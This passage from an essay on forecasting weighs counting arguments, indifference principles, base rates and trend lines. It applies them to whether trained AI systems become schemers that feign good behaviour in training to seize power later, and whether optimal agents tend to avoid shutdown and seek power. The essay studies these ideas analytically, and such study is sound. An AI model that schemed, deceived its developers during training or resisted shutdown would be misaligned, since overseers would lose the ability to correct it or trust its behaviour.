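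Reasoning from typicality can also give wrong conclusions about the past. Suppose 70% of the molecules are in the left half of the box. In nearly all the arrangements that fit this observation, the gas will be more evenly spread a moment later. But the laws of motion work equally well in reverse, so in nearly all of those arrangements the gas was also more evenly spread a moment earlier. If someone has just let the gas in through a valve on the left, this conclusion is false. Physicists therefore need both a count and an assumption about how the gas started.

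### The principle of indifference

When people have no such physical reason, they often fall back on the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possibility the same probability unless they know of a reason to favour some. This works for coins and dice, but *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues that it does so because people build them to make the outcomes equally likely. A falling die could come to rest at any angle, but it almost never stops on a corner. Someone can also use the principle to give any event a 50% chance by dividing the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't".

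In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed how serious the problem is with a question about a random *chord*, a straight line between two points on a circle. If an equilateral triangle sits inside the circle with its corners touching it, how likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it depends on how we choose the chord. If we choose its two ends at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3. We can turn the triangle so that one corner is at one end of the chord, and the chord is then longer than a side only if its other end lies on the opposite third of the circle. If we choose the chord's distance from the centre at random, the probability is 1/2, because the chord is longer than a side whenever that distance is less than half the radius. If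 we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4, because the midpoint has to fall within a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. All three methods choose from the same chords, but the first treats equal arcs as equally likely, the second equal ranges of distance, and the third equal areas.

The question has a definite answer once someone specifies how the chord is chosen. If two spins of a spinner at the centre of the circle pick the chord's endpoints, the probability is 1/3. If the chord is instead made by throwing a long straw from far away onto a small circle on the floor, the probability is about 1/2.

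The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Belrose and Pope quote, proposes applying indifference only to the variable that explains the others. Suppose a machine cuts cubes with sides of up to 10 centimetres, and a worker sets the length of the side. Indifference about the length implies that half the cubes have sides under 5 centimetres, while indifference about the volume implies that one in eight do. Under Huemer's rule, we should apply indifference to the length, because it determines the volume. Following the rule requires knowing something about how the machine works.

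### The counting argument for scheming

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses *schemers*, models that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. For example, a schemer that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible might answer every question helpfully during training so that its developers deploy it without changing its goal.

Developers train a neural network by *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's *parameters* (its internal numbers) to improve its results. Carlsmith compares the goals that would earn a high reward in training. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost all of them give it a reason to perform well for now. In that sense there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the high scorers, so other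 things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

Carlsmith finds a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument, more convincing. He reasons that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human level, pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation, if developers train it with standard methods on varied, long real-world tasks. He based that figure on personal judgement rather than a count.

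#### The same argument about overfitting

Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that trained neural networks will *overfit*, meaning that they will get their training examples right but fail on new ones. A network has to follow a fairly specific rule to generalise to new examples, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything outside the training set. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, so by this reasoning we should expect training to select one, other things being equal.

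One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers for each pair, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign an answer to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of these get all 992 training sums right. The share of those that also get more than half of the other sums right is too small for standard software to calculate, yet trained networks learn to add.

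Networks can also represent the bad rules. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Their parameters were often close to those of an ordinarily trained network that got 98.5% of new examples right. There are therefore a great many bad solutions that ordinary training could reach but doesn't.

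The comparison is limited because engineers have spent decades choosing network designs and training methods that generalise well. Their success against overfitting shows that counting possible rules is a poor way to predict what training produces, but it is weaker evidence about a failure that nobody has yet learned to avoid. Belrose and Pope need further evidence for their estimate that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

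#### Counting parameters instead of rules

In comments on the essay, defenders of the counting argument replied that one should count parameter settings, or the algorithms they produce, and weight them by how training works. Many settings can produce the same simple rule, while a complicated rule may need exact values for nearly all the parameters.

Suppose a program is a string of 20 binary digits, and any digits it doesn't need have no effect. A rule that takes 5 digits to specify leaves 15 free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 strings produce it, while a rule that takes all 20 comes from only one string. A random string is therefore 32,768 times as likely to produce that simple rule as that complicated one, even if complicated rules are far more numerous. This way of counting can explain why networks generalise, so the comparison with overfitting does not apply to it.

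Giving simpler goals more weight can still favour schemers, depending on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose each description of k binary digits has a weight of 2⁻ᵏ, and the goal that developers want takes 10 digits, so that its weight is 1/1,024. If no description is the beginning of another, the weights of all possible goals add up to at most 1, however many goals there are. A schemer's description must include both its goal and whatever makes it perform well in training for strategic reasons. If the second part takes 5 digits, all schemers together could weigh up to 32 times as much as the intended goal. If it takes 15, they weigh at most 1/32 as much.

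One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay accepted that a schemer needs more computation, because it has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, and that this is some evidence against scheming, though perhaps very little. The commenter argued that the extra computation should be small for a powerful AI, because anyone discussing such a system already assumes that it can plan and deceive. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on noticing subtle signs that it could escape.

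Another commenter pointed to an experiment with a video game. In training, a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem. A huge number of strange rules would also have fitted the altered training, but the agent learned the intended one. However, this agent was far too simple to scheme. Moving the coin might not help with a capable schemer, because it would collect the coin in training whatever its real goal was.

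#### Whether goals are the right things to count

Belrose and Pope also doubt that training selects among goals. Under Huemer's rule, indifference about goals would make sense if a network stored its goal in a separate place and the rest of its behaviour followed from that goal. They think that behaviour comes first and that "goal" is a label people give to patterns in it. They don't expect training to produce a network with an exchangeable goal, because it would have to keep knowledge that might serve some other goal, which is inefficient.

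Belrose and Pope argue that even a system with an explicit objective need not direct everything it does toward that objective. Their example is a hospital program that asks a language model for many operation plans and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, according to a network trained on past cases. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They see no reason why it would choose blackmail, because a plan about cleaning better matches the features of past safe plans. The program would be useless, but it wouldn't be scheming. The example doesn't show that more capable systems would fail in the same way.

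### Shutdown and permuted rewards

The counting argument about power starts from the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. Some things, such as survival and resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, so agents with many different goals are likely to pursue them. The argument doesn't require most goals to be bad. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of the thesis into a theorem.

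In a small example, an agent chooses between two doors. The left door shuts it down permanently. The right door leads to a hall, from which it can go to room A or room B and stay there. The agent maximizes its long-run average reward per step, so only the reward in its final state matters. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown, A and B in six different orders. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four the agent does better by going right. If all six orders are equally likely, an optimal agent avoids shutdown with probability 2/3. With 99 rooms instead of two, the probability would be 99%.

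The count can be correct even if the orders aren't equally likely. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider all its *permutations*, the versions that assign the same rewards to different states. They say that an action "tends to" be optimal if it is optimal for at least as many permutations as the alternative. They prove that moving towards the larger of two sets of possible final states tends to be optimal if the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one. The count gives a probability only if the rewards are *exchangeable*, meaning that swapping the rewards of two states doesn't change how likely an assignment is. In a footnote, they acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice.

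Their definition of power also depends on which rewards are likely:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is the agent's state, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V* is the largest total reward the agent can collect from s onward. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. E is the average over possible reward functions. If each reward is an independent random number from 0 to 1, the agent's power is 1/2 once it has shut down and 2/3 in the hall, because the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3.

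The theorem also covers much larger worlds, such as Pac-Man. If the ghosts catch the player, the game ends in one final state, while a surviving player can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most of them do not resemble the game's score.

The proofs apply to optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks aren't fully observable and that even superhuman trained systems rarely behave optimally, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over. They also conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

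### What a random agent would choose

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) grants for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random. He assumes that each possible world is as likely as any other to satisfy the AI, that the AI is as likely to like a world more than expected as less, and that its liking for one world reveals nothing about its liking for another. Under these assumptions, the AI is equally likely to prefer either act in any single choice between two.

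This is consistent with the two-thirds result. Suppose a coin flip decides between rooms A and B behind the right door. The agent then compares the reward for shutdown with the average of the other two rewards, and under Gallow's assumptions each option is better half the time. In the original example, the right door has an advantage only because the agent can choose a room later. Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later.

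With three or more acts, he also finds a bias towards those that leave less to chance. If an act leads to each world W with probability P(W), he measures how little it leaves to chance by

√(Σ P(W)²).

If an AI's random likings for single worlds have a standard deviation of 1, its liking for an act has a standard deviation of 1 when the result is certain, 0.71 for a fifty-fifty gamble and 0.5 for an even gamble among four worlds. Several random likings usually average out to a middling value, so an act with a single sure result is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be modest. In one illustration, the AI chooses three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. The probability that it chooses any given act out of three is provably at least 25%.

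Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. The preference for certainty could even favour a disruptive AI's destruction, if its continued existence makes the future less certain. He does find a bias towards an AI keeping its present desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, dispute that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it still has.

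Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. He considers a random agent that maximises expected utility (the average value of an act's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) and has preferences that are symmetric between outcomes. If one option lets the agent do everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. Survival is roughly such an option, because a surviving agent can usually still do nothing.

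Real options can rarely be compared so simply. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict what random agents tend to choose. In one of his examples, with ten possible outcomes, option X lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Option Y lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome prefers X, because a good result is certain under X and has an 11/12 chance under Y. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers Y, because its chance is 1/4 under Y and 1/9 under X. For both kinds of agent, the outcome it singles out can be equally likely to be any of the ten, so a forecaster has to know which kind is more common.

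The prediction is stronger if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every random agent would want that, unless its prospects were already very good or the attempt would sacrifice too much. Tarsney adds that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If everyone in a group will accept any pizza topping that someone else suggests, each has absolute power over the order. He also doesn't claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be random.

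#### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a theorem about keeping options open is far from enough to predict catastrophe. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank for it even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. The argument for catastrophe depends on many agents wanting power enough to permanently disempower humanity for it.

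He also changes the count by redescribing the single shutdown state in the two-door example as eight harmless states, in which the agent can only count sheep in different ways. He calls such a closed region Dreamland. There are now ten final states, and if rewards are exchangeable, the best one is in Dreamland with probability 80%. By this reasoning, developers could solve the shutdown problem by giving agents enough ways to count sheep. If this seems absurd because an agent would value all eight states alike, then its rewards are not exchangeable, and the original argument needs a reason to treat shutdown, A and B as exchangeable.

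A defender could reply that an agent left running really can bring about more varied futures than one that counts sheep. This reply is good if the agent's rewards depend on the differences between those futures, but how training shapes its rewards is an empirical question.

Thorstad's other main objection is that permutations of an agent's values may not be values it could easily have had. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Half the permutations of these values rank robbery above helping. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three quarters of the permutations rank a crime highest, but adding these options does not make him more likely to commit one. He expects the same to hold for a capable AI with reasonable but imperfect training. This expectation also needs evidence, since someone can understand a moral rule without caring about it.

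The claim that survival or power "promotes" most goals depends on what it means to promote a goal. Sharadin (2024) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the existing accounts of promotion don't support the dangerous form of the instrumental convergence thesis.

### Evidence that would supply the weights

Turning any of these counts into a probability requires knowing how often a given training process produces each kind of system. The most direct method, similar to the sampling used to measure basin stability, would be to train many networks from different random starting parameters, sort the results into classes and report the shares. If one run in a hundred produced a schemer, there would be only a 5% chance of finding none in 300 runs, so finding none would be good evidence that the rate is below 1%.

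This requires a test that recognises schemers, which by definition perform well in training. If the test catches only half of them, 300 clean results are only as strong evidence against a rate of 2% or more as they would be against a rate of 1% or more with a perfect test. Researchers could estimate how many schemers the test misses by deliberately training some networks to scheme, although a schemer that arose by itself might look different. Hundreds of runs would be practical only with fairly small networks, so researchers would also need to repeat the measurements at several sizes to see whether the rates change.

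They could also test the proposed weights directly on small networks by picking parameters at random, keeping only the settings that fit the training data, and comparing how these networks and trained networks behave on new data. If the two groups behaved alike, counting parameter settings would be a reasonable substitute for running the training. If not, the weights would also have to account for the path that training takes.

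For the theorem about power, the missing evidence is about the rewards. Suppose developers reward the agent with the two doors for accepting shutdown, and this makes each of the two orders that favour shutdown 20 times as likely as each of the other four. The probability that an optimal agent accepts shutdown then rises from 1/3 to 40/44, or about 91%, even though only two of the six orders favour it. But if agents that prefer to stay on would also accept shutdown during training, for strategic reasons, a forecaster can't use good behaviour in training to tell which order an agent has, and would have to keep the original estimate of 1/3.

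## Base rates and trend lines

Researchers could measure how often scheming occurs by training hundreds of networks and counting the ones that scheme, instead of deducing the frequency from a list of possibilities. Forecasters can rarely run hundreds of trials, so they usually have to use past cases or extend a line through past measurements. Neither method requires a theory of how the system works, but both assume that whatever produced the record will keep producing similar results.

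### Forming a base rate

A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in a class of similar past cases, which forecasters call the *reference class*. If 8 of a host's last 10 parties were over by two in the morning, the base rate is 80%. With very few cases, the raw share can be absurd. A host whose only previous party ended on time would have a base rate of 100%. Laplace proposed a correction. If the outcome occurred s times in n cases, the probability that it occurs next time is

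(s + 1)/(n + 2).

This gives 9/12, or 75%, for the host with ten parties, and 2/3 for the host with one. The rule follows from three assumptions. Every party has the same unknown chance p of ending on time, whether one party ends on time doesn't affect the others, and before the first party all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After s successes in n cases, each value of p has a weight proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ, and the average of p under these weights is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The third assumption applies the principle of indifference, but it affects the answer less as cases accumulate. With 800 successes in 1,000 cases, the rule gives 79.9%.

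Laplace applied the rule of succession to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that anyone who understood what causes day and night should be far more confident.

The answer can also depend on where the record starts. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war from 1946 to 2025, so the rule gives a chance of 1/82, or 1.2%, for the following year. If the record starts in 1945, it includes the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the chance roughly doubles to 2/83, or 2.4%.

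### Which cases are similar?

Suppose the host is giving a birthday party for twenty guests, and the neighbour has kept records of 40 earlier parties.

| Reference class | Over by two | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|
| All the host's parties | 30 of 40 | 74% |
| Birthday parties | 2 of 8 | 30% |
| Parties with about twenty guests | 9 of 10 | 83% |
| Birthday parties with about twenty guests | 1 of 1 | 67% |

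Tonight's party belongs to all four classes. The last class is the most similar to it but contains only one case. If the neighbour knows that birthday parties run late because the host serves the cake at midnight, he or she should give the 30% the most weight. But the neighbour would then be using knowledge of what makes parties end, and the method is supposed to work without that knowledge.

Real decisions raise the same problem. Sempere suggests in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that someone thinking of founding a start-up could look at the success rate of start-ups, all new businesses, their friends' start-ups, or their own past projects.

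### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about reference classes for AI in a series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They disagreed most about whether a single hand-programmed AI would change suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

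Hanson relied on the history of growth, which in his account had sped up abruptly about four times, with animal brains some 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. From these intervals he estimated that another speed-up was perhaps already overdue and would be substantially overdue within a century, and that output would then double in between a week and a month. He also cited a precedent for a small team with self-improving tools, Douglas Engelbart's group, which in the 1960s used computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 the group demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, but it lost most of its funding a few years later and never came close to dominance. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community.

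Yudkowsky accepted that past cases are the best guide when they share the same causes and people tend to be too optimistic, as with project deadlines. He called relying on them the *outside view*, and thought it fails when the causes change. His example was Moore's law, the regular growth in the power of computer chips. Human engineers produced that trend, so if minds running a million times faster took over the design work, nobody should expect the old doubling time to hold. A forecaster would have to use what he called the *weak inside view*, reasoning about the causes and accepting a rough conclusion, such as "progress will speed up", without a number.

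Hanson replied that every comparison ignores some features and should be judged by whether it keeps the relevant ones. A hammer's weight and volume help to predict how awkward it is to carry, while its colour and texture help to predict whether it would look good on a wall. He trusted the categories of growth economics because thousands of researchers had tried them out over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had worked out his own categories. Yudkowsky answered that anyone who puts farming, industry and self-improving AI in one class has already assumed that they work alike.

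The midnight cake example supports Yudkowsky's last point, since choosing a reference class takes some causal knowledge. But a causal argument without a track record isn't automatically better than an extrapolated trend. Yudkowsky admitted that he could hardly think of a historical case where an argument like his had contradicted such a trend, so nobody could check which is usually right. Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that his growth series would not continue roughly as before.

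Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tested that series of dates by imagining slightly different histories. A different climate could have shifted the start of farming, and industry might have come much later if Europe had lacked coal. If the dates could easily have been different, their spacing is weak evidence about the next one. Moore's law held up better, because they found it hard to imagine anything that would reliably break it while technological civilisation survived, except perhaps removing free markets.

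In 2008 both men discussed hand-written programs and computer copies of human brains as routes to machine intelligence. Sempere points out that observers in general failed to predict the rise of large language models, and he singles out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works.

### Forecasts checked after 25 years

Few studies have tested long-range forecasts. Researchers have to wait decades for results, and Open Philanthropy notes that old forecasts are often too vague to score or depend on information that nobody can find any more.

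*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. The forecasters gave the probability that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 5 of the 42 questions about nuclear weapons (12%) and 9 of the 40 about borders (23%).

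The 12% depends on which countries the researchers asked about. They left out places like Iceland and Fiji, which nobody expected to build a bomb. If they had asked about 200 countries in each of the two years, the same five cases would have given a base rate of about 1%.

The Brier score of a forecast is (f − x)², where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a share p of the events happen, someone who always predicts "no change", giving every event a probability of 0, has an average score of p. Someone who gives every event the probability p has an average score of p(1 − p).

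| 25-year forecasts | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Always giving the base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Non-experts | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The forecasters beat the base rate in this comparison, even though it was calculated from the actual results, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. The experts on nuclear weapons gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to the others.

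*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators by the same team, measures how well the forecasts separated events from non-events. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen event had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event, so guessing gives 0.5. For the nuclear experts, it fell only from 0.98 over 5 years to 0.97 over 25. For borders, it fell from 0.86 to 0.75, and expertise didn't help. The reply adopts a commentator's explanation that building a bomb has a few well-defined requirements, while borders change for many local reasons. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (Poast, 2023) adds that non-experts overestimate how easy it is to develop a nuclear weapon. If this explanation is right, the experts beat the base rate because they knew part of the mechanism.

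The evidence is thin, though. The five nuclear cases come from only three countries, because the researchers counted Pakistan and North Korea in both years and India once. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they warn against sweeping conclusions. The study shows that forecasters can have skill over 25 years on some questions, but not how common such questions are.

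#### Stretching a base rate over time

If an event has probability f in each period and the periods are independent, its probability over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

A 1% yearly risk thus compounds to 63% over a century. Tetlock and colleagues' data offer a rough test of the formula. One of the 42 nuclear questions came true within five years, which implies 11% over 25 years, close to the actual 12%. Four of the 40 border questions came true within five years, which implies 41% over 25 years, well above the actual 23%. With so few events, this gap could be due to chance. It would also arise if some borders were much more fragile than others and changed early, leaving mostly stable ones.

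#### When nothing happens for a long time

Sempere warns that always predicting "no change" scores well until a change happens. Suppose a catastrophe has a true probability of 2% a year, and forecasts are scored by squared error, where lower is better. In every quiet year, a forecaster who says 0% scores 0 and one who correctly says 2% scores 0.0004, so the worse forecaster has the better record. Even after 50 years with one catastrophe, the better forecaster is only slightly ahead, with a total of 0.98 against 1.00.

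In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues collected forecasts about nuclear war. Proliferation experts put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, while the other forecasters put it at 13%. The experts scored better because no war came, but they would have scored worse if one had. A single outcome isn't enough to tell which group estimated the risk correctly.

### Sixty years of predictions about AI

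Armstrong and colleagues used a database of 257 predictions about AI made from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The predicted dates up to 2100 had a standard deviation of 26 years. Experts disagreed about as much as non-experts did. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future, and predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

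The predicted dates are so scattered that most must be far from the truth, whatever it is, but the scatter is not evidence that human-level AI is near or distant. The database also contains only published predictions, and people with striking opinions may publish more often. Armstrong and colleagues expected poor results anyway, because experts judge best when they repeat similar tasks and soon learn whether they were right, and people predicting when AI will arrive can do neither.

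Two of their case studies show how much a forecast depends on the reference class. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which introduced the term "artificial intelligence", expected ten people to make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as the use of language. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that these scientists had often solved hard problems with simple models and assumed this would be another. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, put the field in a different class, in which early successes lead to grand claims and then to disappointment. Both used the outside view, and Dreyfus was right about the years that followed. But Armstrong and colleagues think anyone comparing credentials at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth group.

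### Extending a line

Someone who extends a trend line uses past changes as the reference class for the next change. Armstrong and colleagues think this works best for what they call grind, progress that comes from applying more work and resources. Moore's law reflects the combined efforts of many engineers in many fields, so one team's failure barely affects the trend. It is harder to predict when progress that needs a new insight will happen. Mathematicians have worked on the Riemann hypothesis since the nineteenth century, but they have no trend line from which to predict the date of a proof.

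A reliable trend may also concern the wrong quantity. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations per second and used Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029. His prediction requires computing power to keep growing and programmers to know how to turn that power into intelligence, but Moore's law gives no information about the second condition.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do to some degree, but is misleading for tasks AI can't yet do. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, but it didn't mention question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics. Extrapolating from that table would have predicted improvements in the listed abilities but not the arrival of the missing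 ones.

For the missing abilities, Erdil proposes reasoning from the human brain. He assumes that finding a good enough training algorithm could take anywhere from the computation people have already spent, which is at most about 10³⁰ operations, to 10⁴⁵, his upper limit for what evolution could have used. He treats every factor of ten in this range as equally likely, which is another use of the principle of indifference. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover 3 of the 15 factors of ten, a 20% chance, which he halves to allow for errors in the model. He then argues that the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 is higher. If he had instead treated equal amounts of computation as equally likely, the 20% would shrink to about one in a trillion.

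### Scaling laws

Some of the most regular trend lines in AI describe how well a language model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. Its *loss* is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the one that came next. A model that always gave the correct one a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls smoothly as developers increase the *compute*, the total number of calculations in training. The usual formula is

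L(C) = aC⁻ᵇ + c.

Here C is the compute, and a, b and c are positive constants that researchers fit to the results. No amount of compute can lower the loss below c, because text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues left c out and found an exponent b of about 0.05. With that exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

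Suppose three training runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, have losses of 4, 3 and 2.5. The drops are 1 and 0.5, which fits a formula where each tenfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss above a floor of 2. For a run with 10,000 times the compute of the third, the formula predicts a loss of 2 + 0.5/16, or about 2.03. A forecaster who assumed the whole loss keeps shrinking by a sixth with each tenfold increase would predict 1.21, which is below the floor.

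OpenAI made a real forecast of this kind for GPT-4, released in 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI's researchers fitted the formula to runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they accurately predicted its final loss on computer code that was not in the training data. They did not need to know how any of the networks would predict the code.

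Researchers still debate why the curve has this shape. Its smoothness is less surprising, since the loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions, and a sudden improvement on one kind of sentence barely changes it. The forecast depends on everything else about training staying the same. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should spend most of their extra compute on larger networks. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind adjusted the training settings more carefully and found that network size and the amount of text should grow together. Their model beat one four times its size trained with the same compute. The earlier curve described a particular way of training, and improving the method produced a different curve.

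### From loss to abilities

People who use a language model care less about its average loss than about whether it can repair a program or answer a medical question. A smooth fall in the loss can produce a sudden change in these abilities. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability 0.5, it completes the task about 0.1% of the time. Raising that probability to 0.65 increases the success rate to only 1.3%. The same increase from 0.8 to 0.95 takes the success rate from 11% to 60%. A forecaster who saw only the early results might conclude that the model was not improving.

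Multiple-choice tests create another difficulty, which Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues analysed in 2024. Suppose a model answers a question correctly because it gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and no wrong answer more than 0.25. With more training, the probability of the right answer rises to 0.4, but that of one wrong answer rises to 0.45, so the model now gets the question wrong. To forecast its test score, researchers would have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

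Extrapolating from smaller models mostly worked for one test in the GPT-4 report but would have failed for another. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems, excluding the hardest, from runs with at most a thousandth of its compute. The predictions were good for most levels of difficulty, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. On Hindsight Neglect, in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

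*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, 2025) examined how often such predictions work. Downstream tasks are those researchers test a model on after training, as opposed to predicting text. In existing data on 46 tasks, only 39% showed a smooth, predictable relation between loss and performance. On other tasks, performance jumped, fell with scale, or showed no clear trend. Apparently harmless choices, such as which text researchers used to measure the loss, could change the pattern completely.

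Newer results are more encouraging. In December 2025 Jakub Krajewski and colleagues reported that they could predict accuracy on several popular tests directly from training compute, without first predicting the loss. They kept the ratio of training text to network size fixed and found that the logarithm of accuracy followed a power law. They checked this with models of up to 17 billion parameters. Their finding need not contradict that of Lourie and colleagues, who pooled a wide range of tasks, including ones where models show no steady progress. A forecaster can have some confidence in predictions for a familiar test and an unchanged training method, but much less in predictions about a new ability or how further training will change a model's behaviour.

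### How long a task can an AI complete?

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks progress on many tasks with a single number. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it should complete half the time, measured by how long human experts need. The tasks, more than a hundred of them, all involve software. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time. One can write this curve as

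P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and k is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of one hour or less. A horizon of four hours therefore doesn't mean that the model can be relied on for four-hour tasks.

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on the fit's start date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 update, gave three doubling times. The last column below projects each trend two years forward from 320 minutes, METR's estimate at the time for Claude Opus 4.5.

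| Fit starts in | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6 times | 71 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 254 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1,571 hours |

The forecasts range from under two weeks to about nine months of work, at 40 hours a week. All three lines come from the same measurements. A long window averages over more models but may include a period when progress had different causes, while a short one includes fewer models, so each has more influence. The neighbour had the same problem with the birthday parties, and the records alone aren't enough to solve it.

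A forecaster can look for the reason growth sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, estimates from the update that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, doubling every 110 days, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by reward for success) takes up a sizable share of the compute budget. This is plausible, because a small share can grow faster than the whole budget only for a limited time. But the forecast now depends on a claim about causes, which could be wrong, rather than on extrapolation alone. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time of METR's stricter 80% horizon at 4.2 months, or about 128 days, which is closest to the middle row of the table.

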